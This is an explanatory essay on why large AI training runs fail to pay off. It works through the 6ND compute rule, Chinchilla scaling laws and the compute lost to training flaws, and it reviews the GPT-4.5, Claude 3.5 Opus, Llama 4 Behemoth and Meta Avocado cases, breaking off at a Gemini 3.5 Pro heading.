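# Why large AI training runs fail to pay off and what that implies for the pace of scaling

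## What a large training run is and what it means for one to pay off

A training run is one continuous effort to fit a model's parameters on a cluster of chips, from launch to the final checkpoint, the saved copy of the finished model. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. A training program starts with random values and adjusts them a little at a time until the model's outputs resemble the data. Building a leading AI system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A run pays off if the resulting model is worth the chips, money and months that went into it. Some of the most expensive runs have not paid off, for reasons that vary a good deal.

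### From raw text to a usable model

Before training starts, developers collect text, images and other data, remove duplicates and harmful material, and split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the token that actually follows more likely, and repeats this for trillions of tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a broad range of information but has not been specifically trained to answer questions or perform tasks.

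Engineers track a run's progress through the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident correct guess adds almost nothing and a confident wrong one adds a lot. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) describes a small model, with 2 billion parameters, that a team at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States trained on 7.77 trillion tokens. Its final loss was 2.03. In natural logarithms, the usual unit, this means the geometric average of the probabilities it gave to the correct tokens was about 13%.

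Post-training covers everything developers do to the model after pretraining. They may fine-tune it on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it according to a score for the result. The score can reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer. Post-training has traditionally needed much less compute and much more human labour than pretraining. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes an increasing part of the gains in capability since January 2025 to post-training and to extra computation when people use the model, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and longer pretraining.

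### Counting the operations

Compute is the amount of arithmetic that a run performs. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. For pretraining, a short rule gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The estimate comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) treats it as the common approximation in the field.

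*TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, explains the 6 in 6ND by counting the operations in a single layer with n parameters. In the forward pass, each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the product is added to a running sum. These two operations per parameter make 2n per token. The backward pass then calculates how changes in the layer's inputs and parameters would affect the loss. The calculation for the inputs takes 2n operations, and its result is needed to adjust the layer before. The calculation for the parameters takes another 2n, and its result is used to update them. The total is 6n per token, and summing over all layers and all tokens gives 6ND.

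The rule leaves out the part of a transformer's computation that grows with the length of the text. Transformers, the design behind most current models, do this computation in their attention mechanism, which relates each token to others in the same text. By the formulas in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the omission is harmless as long as the text length is much smaller than 12 times the model's width (how many numbers the model uses to represent one token). With a width of 10,000, attention adds about 7% for texts of 8,000 tokens, but over 80% for texts of 100,000 tokens, which is too much for the rule to be a good guide. The rule also needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, the experts. Most parameters are then unused for any given token, so N should count only the active ones, as it does in the formula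 for computing time in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*.

### The price of one run

By the rule, training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13, or about 10^26 FLOP, roughly a thousand times the compute of Argonne's 2-billion-parameter model. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy, a blog that summarised the Safety Report's findings.

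Suppose the developer has 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second. No run reaches that speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of the theoretical speed that a run does achieve is its utilisation. At 40%:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

That comes to 69.4 million chip-hours. *The Great GPU Shortage*, a market report by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the March 2026 price of an H100 as $2.35 an hour on a one-year contract. At that price, the chip-hours would cost about $163 million. On-demand prices, at least, have since risen. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* gives $4.50 an hour as the on-demand rate at the cloud company Nebius from 1 October 2026. A developer who wants 100,000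 chips would negotiate a contract and pay less than that, so the last column below is more an upper limit than an estimate.

| Utilisation | Duration on 100,000 H100s | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.35 an hour | Cost at $4.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 29 days | 69 million | $163 million | $312 million |
| 35% | 33 days | 79 million | $187 million | $357 million |
| 15% | 77 days | 185 million | $435 million | $833 million |

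Utilisation matters as much as the price, and 40%, the figure AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumes, is on the optimistic side. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35% for pretraining, though for the H800, a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections. On Argonne's machine, which has Intel chips, Foreman measured 17 to 22% for a model with 20 billion parameters and 9 to 12% for the one with 2 billion. Adding chips can lower utilisation further. In the standard way of dividing up the work, more chips shorten the calculation but not the time they need to exchange parameters, so beyond some point they mostly wait. RL has even lower utilisation, because the model spends much of the run generating attempts. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% for RL in their main text but 1 to 10% in their appendix, which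 suggests that outsiders know little about the real figure.

Actual runs can last far longer than 29 days. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

### Why it is a bet

A large training run takes a small share of the richest developers' money but a much larger share of their chips. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and $163 million is a third of one per cent of that. But a run needs many chips at once, with fast connections between them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $6.8 billion in 2024 on compute for research, training and serving users. At $2 an hour, that would rent about 390,000 H100s around the clock for a year. By this rough estimate, a run on 40,000 to 100,000 chips would have taken between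 a tenth and a quarter of the company's average capacity for as long as it lasted. Launching one is therefore a serious decision, because other experiments have to wait.

The share is smaller over a whole year. Denain and Wu find that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024, and in roughly comparable periods 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers. The rest went to things such as experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A large run that failed outright would therefore be counted in the remaining 80 or 90%, which looks like exploration, and nobody outside the company could tell how big it had been.

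Developers also can't rehearse a large run, because a full-size trial would cost as much as the run itself. Teams instead make smaller "derisking" runs and extrapolate, but some faults appear only at full size. At Argonne, models of 2 and 20 billion parameters trained acceptably, but the 80-billion-parameter run broke down within 14 steps under each of three optimizers (the rules that turn the backward pass into parameter changes). Foreman attributes the breakdown to the limited precision of the number format at that model's width, a limit the smaller models had not tested as severely.

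A failure after fourteen steps at least wastes little compute. Another Argonne run, with 2 billion parameters and an optimizer named Muon, diverged only after about 1.1 trillion tokens. Faults that produce no error message and leave the loss looking normal are worse, and Foreman singles them out as the dangerous ones. Even a base model with an excellent loss still has to go through post-training, so the developer learns what it is good for only after paying for most of the compute.

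### Five outcomes that people call failure

The case for scaling rests on two claims. The first is that more compute, with a sound training recipe, lowers the loss by a predictable amount. A scaling law is the fitted formula used to predict that amount. The second is that a lower loss makes the model better at work that people want done. A disappointing run may be evidence against either claim, both, or neither.

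A run may diverge or crash, as the 80-billion-parameter one did. The loss shoots up or becomes NaN (not a number), or hardware faults halt the work and engineers restart from the last checkpoint. This is an engineering failure, and we can infer little from it about how good the model would have been. It would count against scaling only if runs became unstable faster than engineers found remedies. In the Argonne case, Foreman lists fairly ordinary remedies, a slower start and a cap on the size of each adjustment.

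A run may also finish with a higher loss than the scaling law predicted. This is the hardest outcome to interpret, because a bug nobody has found looks the same as a law that has stopped holding. If the cause is a silent bug, an error that lets training continue but makes the model worse, then the law was right and the run did not follow the recipe. If engineers search and find no fault, the first claim is in doubt, because the returns to compute may be smaller than the formula implied.

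If the loss instead reaches the expected value but the model still does poorly on tasks, that result bears on the second claim and is the most direct evidence against scaling as a route to useful systems. Foreman tells newcomers that "Loss falling is necessary, not sufficient" and checks every model against separate tests. Poor task results still warrant some caution, since weak post-training can hide what a good base model can do.

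Some models are good but lose money. Generating a token takes only the forward pass, about 2N operations, so a model with ten times the active parameters needs ten times the arithmetic for every token it serves. That is a third of the compute needed to train on one token, so serving a model has used as much compute as training it once users have generated three times as many tokens as it saw in training. A large model can be the best available and still cost more than customers will pay. It can also arrive late, since a competitor who starts later has newer chips and methods. According to Epoch AI, frontier training times have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and runs of more than about nine months are economically sub-optimal. Neither problem contradicts the two claims, but both weaken the business case for the next, bigger run, which may matter more to whoever approves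 it.

Finally, a developer may withhold a working model for safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. A developer who doubts that such safeguards are enough can withhold the model instead. The run then earns nothing, at least until the model is released, but it is still evidence in favor of scaling, because the developer withheld the model for what it can do.

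### What the dispute is about

Outsiders usually see only that a model disappointed or never appeared, and they disagree about what to infer. Some think failed runs are a temporary problem, and that later runs will go smoothly once developers have worked through a list of faults. Others see them as a sign of diminishing returns, which would mean that even runs without faults should begin to disappoint. Still others think a flawed run leaves a model worse than its compute would allow, so fixing the flaw should improve the model without more chips.

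The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked an unnamed practitioner whether training runs fail in a handful of ways that a laboratory can master once, or whether each new scale brings new ones. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's notes, the practitioner expected new ones because numerical errors alone can arise in so many ways. This is one person's opinion, reported second-hand. If it is right, laboratories will keep incurring losses from new kinds of failure as they scale up, though those losses may or may not be recoverable.

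## What scaling laws promise and how much compute a flaw costs

The cost of a flaw is the gap between what a run achieved and what a flawless run would have achieved with the same chips. Nobody gets to see the flawless run, so developers estimate it with a scaling law. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the final losses:

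L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss due to limited training data. Their sum is the reducible loss. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. People call the formula the Chinchilla law, after the model DeepMind trained to test it.

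### How loss falls with compute

A developer with a budget of C can buy a bigger model or more data, since C ≈ 6ND. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula leaves the loss as a function of N alone. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best balance:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

So the two parts of the reducible loss stay in a fixed ratio however large the budget is. Solving for N shows that the best model size grows as C^(b/(a+b)). The model term is proportional to N^(−a), and the data term keeps pace with it, so the whole reducible loss falls as a single power of compute:

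L − E ∝ C^(−g), where g = ab/(a+b)

With the unrounded exponents (a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849), g is 0.155. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.155), or 0.70, a 30% reduction. The next tenfold increase removes 30% of what is left. Diminishing returns are therefore part of the law and are not by themselves a reason to think that anything has gone wrong.

### The price of a flaw

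Suppose a fault raises the reducible loss by a fraction f. A flawless run could have reached the same loss with less compute, C′, which is the flawed run's effective compute:

C′/C = (1 + f)^(−1/g)

Since 1/g is about 6.5, small flaws are expensive. The first percentage point of extra reducible loss wastes about 6% of the compute.

| Rise in reducible loss | Compute wasted, original constants | Compute wasted, replication constants |
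|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 5% |
| 5% | 27% | 24% |
| 10% | 46% | 41% |
| 20% | 69% | 64% |
| 43% | 90% | 87% |

On a training run that costs $163 million, a flaw that raises the reducible loss by 5% wastes about $44 million. A flaw that raises it by 43% cancels the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. Conversely, a change of method that cuts the reducible loss by 5% has the same effect as using about 1.4 times the compute, which makes it a compute multiplier of 1.4.

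The last column uses constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). The team at Epoch AI recovered the results of 240 of the DeepMind runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, which makes g 0.178. The original fit itself contained a silent bug. The code averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them, and the resulting small values made the optimizer stop too early. This produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 runs.

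The two sets of constants roughly agree on how much compute is wasted for a given percentage rise in reducible loss. But engineers only see the total loss, and to find the reducible part they have to subtract E, which nobody can measure directly. For a balanced run of 10^26 FLOP, the original constants give a reducible loss of 0.101 out of a total of 1.795, while the replication gives 0.063 out of 1.880. A flaw that raised reducible loss by 5% would therefore raise the total by only 0.005 or 0.003. If the total loss came out 0.01 too high, the run would have wasted 46% of its compute by the original constants and 56% by the replication. Both calculations also extrapolate a long way, since 10^26 FLOP is about 2,000 times what the largest model in the DeepMind study would have used on the study's largest amount of data.

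Scaling laws that fit the same runs equally well can give very different forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four real sets of scaling runs, fitted the Chinchilla formula in the usual way, and searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. They then extrapolated the most and least optimistic fits to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute these two fits implied for the same target loss differed by a factor of 14 in one set and 146 in another. Part of the spread comes from fitting methods that stop short of the best solution, but on synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75. A run may therefore miss its forecast even if it has no bug and the scaling law still holds, because the data allowed many other forecasts.

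Estimates of the compute a flaw wastes are more robust than the forecasts, because they depend only on g. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) deliberately miscounts the parameters of every DeepMind model by up to 40 million, nearly the size of the smallest one, and refits the formula. The exponent a moved between 0.20 and 0.48, while b hardly changed. Even at these extremes, a 10% flaw would waste between 37% and 52% of the compute. The formula may also change. *Skaling* (2026) tests a version that combines features of the Chinchilla law and an earlier one, and this version mostly extrapolates with smaller errors.

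The table's figures also hold only if a fault does the same proportional harm at every scale. A fault could instead make the loss fall more slowly as compute grows. If it lowered g from 0.155 to 0.145, it would waste 14% of the compute after a tenfold scale-up and 36% after a thousandfold one. A fault of this kind would look like noise in small derisking runs.

### A generation of badly balanced runs

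The plan for a run can also be flawed. In 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* concluded that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27, a result often called the Kaplan law after the paper's first author. By this rule, ten times the compute calls for a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow at about the same rate, roughly 3.2 times each. By then, developers had built ever larger models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

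The Chinchilla formula can estimate the effect of this mistake. The last two columns below compare each model's predicted loss with that of a balanced run with the same compute.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute wasted, original constants | Compute wasted, replication constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 58% | 39% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 68% | 50% |
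| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 79% | 66% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 9% | under 1% |

These estimates come from a formula and differ a good deal between the two columns, but even the lower ones are large. By these estimates, DeepMind could have reached Gopher's loss with between a third and a half of the compute. DeepMind could not have seen this in a training log, because a badly balanced run can proceed smoothly to the end. The waste only becomes visible when someone trains a better-balanced model.

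DeepMind did this with Chinchilla, using what Hoffmann and colleagues describe as the same compute budget as Gopher's. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as many tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, it did worse on only 4 of the 62 tested. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer, a more precise copy of its weights and a slightly different mix of data, and by the 6ND rule it received about 17% more compute. In a separate test on a 680-million-parameter model, the new optimizer and the extra precision clearly lowered the loss by themselves, so they probably account for some of Chinchilla's advantage. A smaller experiment avoids most of these problems. With 10^21 FLOP each, a model of 2.8 billion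 parameters, about the size the Chinchilla analysis recommended, beat one of 4.7 billion, about the size the Kaplan law recommended.

Why had the 2020 fit misled people? Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and the 2020 study had used one long schedule for all its models, so that short runs ended before the rate had come down. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with over 900 training runs and found that it accounts for little. They reproduced the 2020 study's method on one dataset and got an exponent of 0.84 for model size. They then corrected one thing at a time:

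- Counting the arithmetic in the model's last layer, which the 2020 study had left out, brought the exponent down to 0.71.
- Shortening the warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises from zero, brought it to 0.60.
- Matching the decay of the learning rate to the length of each run only brought it to 0.57.
- Tuning the learning rate, the batch size (how many tokens the model processes between adjustments) and one optimizer setting for each model size brought it to 0.50, even with no decay at all.

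The warmup distorted the results because it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, and some of the small ones should have finished training before then. Small models therefore seemed to need more data than they did, and the amount of data needed seemed to grow only slowly with compute. The counting error also mattered most at small scale. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* reaches a similar conclusion by calculation alone. It shows that leaving out the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary, and studying only models below about 1.5 billion parameters is enough to raise Chinchilla's exponent from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78.

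Correcting the warmup and tuning reduced the loss a lot in Porian and colleagues' small runs but only marginally in their larger ones. So the faults were in the small experiments, and they harmed the large runs planned from them. Anyone who extrapolates from derisking runs takes the same risk.

The correction has held up fairly well. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the model sizes in the DeepMind paper are ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter under each reading. Besiroglu and colleagues also get about 20. The original constants imply about 70, which contradicts how DeepMind trained Chinchilla.

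Developers have since moved away from that ratio on purpose. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget, and a smaller model trained on far more data is cheaper to run. Flaws waste more compute under this practice, because when the model's size is fixed, only more data can make up for a flaw, and the data term is already small. For a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 7.77 trillion tokens, like the one at Argonne, the formula implies that a 5% rise in reducible loss wastes 49% of the compute with the original constants and 60% with the replication's, about twice the share wasted in a balanced run.

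### What has to go right

The Chinchilla law describes runs in which everything else works. One practitioner argued in August 2026 that this condition is hard to meet, because more compute brings steady gains only while the training objective, data, architecture, optimizer and infrastructure are all sound, and each becomes harder to keep sound as models grow. The practitioner lists ten ways to fail and describes the list as tacit knowledge from training models, simplified and possibly wrong in some details. The evidence is stronger for some of the ten than for others.

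The first is a bad objective, one that a model can satisfy without learning much. A classifier, for example, may need only a little of the information in a picture to label it. Next-token prediction has no such shortcut, because the loss falls only if the predictions improve. This is plausible, but the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies don't test it, because all their models had the same objective.

Data can fail in three ways. It may be too simple or too random for larger models to keep improving on it, it may differ from what the developer wants the model to do, or it may contain superficial correlations that the model learns instead of the real structure. There is some theoretical support for the first. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a toy model that predicts each word from the previous one. If a few words are very common and many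 are rare, as in real language, the familiar form of scaling law follows from the model's limited capacity. The predicted curves closely match experiments on two real text datasets. This suggests why ordinary text suits scaling, though the paper did not test data that should make scaling fail. Hoffmann and colleagues also found nearly the same balance between model size and data on web text and on computer code, so the law doesn't depend on one particular dataset.

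The 2020 evidence offers some reassurance about training on data that differs from what the developer wants. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reports that models did worse on kinds of text they had not trained on, but by a roughly constant amount, so improvement on the training text carried over. This result covers only loss, not performance on tasks, and none of these studies tested for superficial correlations.

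An architecture may be unable to express the structure in the data, or it may be expressive enough in theory but let signals fade or explode as they pass through the layers. The 2020 study found that a transformer's proportions hardly matter. A shallow, wide model came within 3% of the loss of a deep, narrow one, though by the study's own law for model size, a 3% increase in loss is equivalent to losing about a third of the parameters. The result is also weak evidence about designs other than transformers. The breakdown of Argonne's 80-billion-parameter run is clearer evidence for the second problem, unstable signals.

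Poor settings and poor optimizers are the two failures with the best independent evidence. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the loss became noticeably worse when they scheduled the learning rate to decay over a run more than 25% longer than the actual one. They also compared two common optimizers, Adam and its variant AdamW. AdamW ended with the lower loss but pulled ahead only about 80% of the way through the schedule, so an engineer who compared the two halfway through would have picked the wrong one. The settings that Porian and colleagues corrected happened to suit larger models better than small ones, and their largest model had only 901 million parameters, so their results are only weak evidence that poor settings matter less as models grow. These experiments also don't show whether developers can carry good settings from small models to very large ones.

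Too little compute is also on the list, because the other problems can't be seen without enough of it. Hoffmann and colleagues offer some support for this. They found that the relation between compute and the lowest achievable loss is slightly curved, so projections from their smallest runs differed from projections from their largest.

Subtle bugs, including causal leaks, which let a model use later tokens while it trains to predict earlier ones, can reportedly be almost harmless in a small model and ruinous in a large one. The averaging error in the Chinchilla fit shows that a strong team can miss a silent bug and publish a very influential paper containing it, but that error affected only the analysis, not the models. The scaling-law studies don't directly test whether bugs get worse with scale, and the main evidence is what engineers report from their own runs.

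## Large models that disappointed, from GPT-4.5 to Gemini 3.5 Pro

Outsiders rarely learn the compute or loss of the largest training runs, so they can't check the runs against a scaling law. They rely on leaks, company statements and, if the model is released, its price and test scores. The best-known disappointments of 2024 to 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and the models disappointed in different ways.

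### Orion, which became GPT-4.5

OpenAI finished an initial round of training for a very large model, code-named Orion, in September 2024. Two months later, Bloomberg reported that Orion had missed OpenAI's target. Bloomberg's sources said the model did poorly on coding questions it hadn't been trained on, partly because OpenAI had too little code to train it with. They also thought it was a smaller improvement over OpenAI's existing models than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.5. By then OpenAI had been post-training Orion for months and still didn't consider it good enough to release.

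*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a newsletter's summary of that autumn's leaks, adds that Orion matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, yet finished with a far smaller lead over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. A model that had only caught up with GPT-4 by that point was never likely to end far ahead, because by the Chinchilla law, going from a quarter of the data to all of it lowers the reducible loss of a balanced run by only about a fifth. (The figure is rough, because the law describes finished runs.) The newsletter also relays a complaint about the data that would count as a real flaw. Employees said that pretraining on synthetic text, which other models had written, made Orion too much like earlier models.

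OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and has never disclosed its compute. Epoch AI estimates that it was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which comes to between 1.1 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP at 35% utilisation. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 probably used 5 to 25 times as much compute, and the usual figure of ten times is a reasonable guess. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost between $170 million and $790 million.

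*OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports GPT-4.5's results on several tests. These include PersonQA, which consists of questions about public figures, and two software engineering tests, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Lancer Diamond.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | Other OpenAI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, correct answers | 78% | 28% | o1: 55% |
| PersonQA, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 0.19 | 0.52 | o1: 0.20 |
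| SWE-bench Verified | 38% | 30.7% | deep research: 61% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond | 32.6% | 23.3% | o3-mini: 10.8%; deep research: about 48% |

GPT-4o was OpenAI's standard model at the time. The systems in the last column are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Deep research is an agent that also searches the web. GPT-4.5 knew far more facts than GPT-4o but was only moderately better at programming.

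GPT-4.5 was also far more expensive than GPT-4o. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, against $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was "out of GPUs". From the start, OpenAI wouldn't promise to keep selling the model to developers. In April 2025 it announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its developer service that July, and recommended the much cheaper GPT-4.1 as the replacement.

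### How much better should GPT-4.5 have been?

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a fair case for GPT-4.5 on the day of its release. He wrote that each increase of 0.5 in the version number represents roughly ten times the pretraining compute, and he found the new model slightly better at everything, in ways that are hard to point to. He didn't expect progress on reasoning problems, because OpenAI had not used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason. Altman had also warned users that it "won't crush benchmarks".

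The Chinchilla formula supports the part about compute. In this formula, ten times the compute removes 30% of the reducible loss. With the original constants, increasing the compute of a balanced run from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP lowers the total loss from about 1.82 to 1.78. The geometric average of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct token then rises from roughly 16% to 17%. OpenAI's data differ from DeepMind's, so these numbers are only an illustration, but a change this small would probably not seem dramatic in conversation.

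People who compared the step with the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were also comparing unequal increases in compute. By the 6ND rule, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so GPT-4 used more than 60 times as much, enough to remove nearly half of the reducible loss. The gap in effective compute was even larger, because GPT-3 was badly balanced between parameters and training data.

However, this explains only why the gain was modest, not whether it was as large as it should have been. Methods improved in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which should have added something to the gain from the extra chips. GPT-4.5, the largest model OpenAI had ever made, also trailed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model without reasoning training. *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024), a SemiAnalysis article, reports that the version of Sonnet released in October 2024 scored 49% on SWE-bench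 Verified. That is 11 points higher than GPT-4.5, which came out four months later. Companies test their models with different software around them, which can account for some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

GPT-4.5 is best described as a good model that cost more than it was worth. Its coding results may also point to a weakness in its training data, as the leaks suggested. The public evidence doesn't show whether its loss matched OpenAI's prediction. OpenAI's engineers did find a bug during training.

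### Claude 3.5 Opus

In 2024, Opus was the largest of Anthropic's Claude models. That year Anthropic replaced the smaller models with 3.5 versions and announced that 3.5 Opus would follow later in the year. By October, the company had removed that promise from parts of its website. It told Bloomberg that this was a marketing decision to list only models that customers could use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast that the company still planned to release the model, but he wouldn't give a date.

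One of Bloomberg's sources gave a different explanation, saying that Anthropic had trained 3.5 Opus and found it better than the old Opus, but by less than it should have been given its size and the cost of building and running it. Nobody has published a credible figure for the model's size. The closest available figure for its cost is Amodei's general remark that training a leading model cost about $100 million in 2024.

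Patel and colleagues rejected this account a month later. They wrote that 3.5 Opus performed well and "scaled appropriately", and that Anthropic had used it internally to generate synthetic training data for 3.5 Sonnet and to help score Sonnet's attempts during RL. They argued that Sonnet improved a lot while the cost of running it hardly changed, so Anthropic had little reason to sell a much more expensive model beside it. If they are right, the run paid off without producing a product, and it would be wrong to count it as a failure because the model was not released.

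But the article cites no source for any of this, and Amodei has since contradicted part of it. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model in any way to train 3.5 Sonnet. The SemiAnalysis claim concerns the October 2024 upgrade, and he didn't say whether he meant that version, the original from June 2024, or both. As Anthropic's CEO, he is in a position to know, so his denial should carry more weight than an unsourced claim, at least for the original version.

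The two accounts of how well Opus trained can both be true. Its loss may have fallen as the scaling law predicted, which would count as scaling appropriately, while its test scores rose less than Anthropic had hoped. In both accounts, the model was expensive for what it could do. That makes it another good model that lost out on cost, possibly with weak task results as well. Anthropic never released it, and the next Opus, Claude Opus 4, came out in May 2025.

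### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025 and announced a third, Behemoth, which was still in training. Early users found the released models weaker in practice than their published scores suggested. Maverick's high rank on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, came from an experimental version that Meta had not released. Some practitioners have since blamed bugs in training for the weak performance.

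Whatever went wrong with Maverick and Scout, they are weak evidence about scale, because their training runs weren't large. Each model has 17 billion active parameters. Meta trained Maverick on about 22 trillion tokens and Scout on about 40 trillion, so by the 6ND rule their training compute was 2 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, had used about ten times as much compute the year before.

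Behemoth was the large run. Meta gave its size as 288 billion active parameters out of nearly 2 trillion in total, and described a training set of more than 30 trillion tokens. Those figures imply about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than GPT-4 but well below GPT-4.5. Meta claimed that the unfinished model beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests. It also said it had trained the smaller Maverick model to imitate Behemoth's predictions, a technique called distillation. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth enough, and the model never came out.

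If both accounts are true, Behemoth did well on standard tests but was not good enough to sell. That fits poor performance on tasks better than a failure of training. Using it as a teacher recovered some of its value, but perhaps not much, given how Maverick turned out.

The consequences for Meta were much bigger than the price of the chips. In June 2025 it invested $14.3 billion in the start-up Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. A New York Times article, carried by The Indian Express in March 2026, presents this as an attempt to prevent further setbacks after Llama 4.

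### Avocado

Wang's new laboratory at Meta, which has around 100 employees, finished pretraining a model code-named Avocado at the end of 2025. The team began post-training in January and aimed to release the model in mid-March. According to The Indian Express, internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing then showed that it trailed the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Meta postponed it until at least May. Meta's AI leaders discussed temporarily licensing Google's Gemini for Meta's own products.

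In the tests, Avocado beat Gemini 2.5, from March 2025, but not Gemini 3.0, from November. It would therefore have been competitive if Meta had released it around the middle of 2025, but it hadn't finished pretraining by then. The article gives no figure for the model's compute and no sign that it underperformed for that compute. It was better than Meta's previous model, and the only reported problem is that competitors were further ahead. That means Avocado was late, which is almost no evidence about whether scaling works.

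A Meta spokesman replied that the next model would be good and would "show the rapid trajectory we're on". The delay was short. Axios reported on 8 April 2026 that Meta had released Muse Spark, its first model under Wang. Given the timing, Muse Spark is probably the public name for Avocado. By early September, half a year after Meta had considered renting Google's model, a later version called Muse Spark 1.3 ranked above all of Google's models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely watched combination of tests (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, Fortune).

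### Gemini 3.5 Pro

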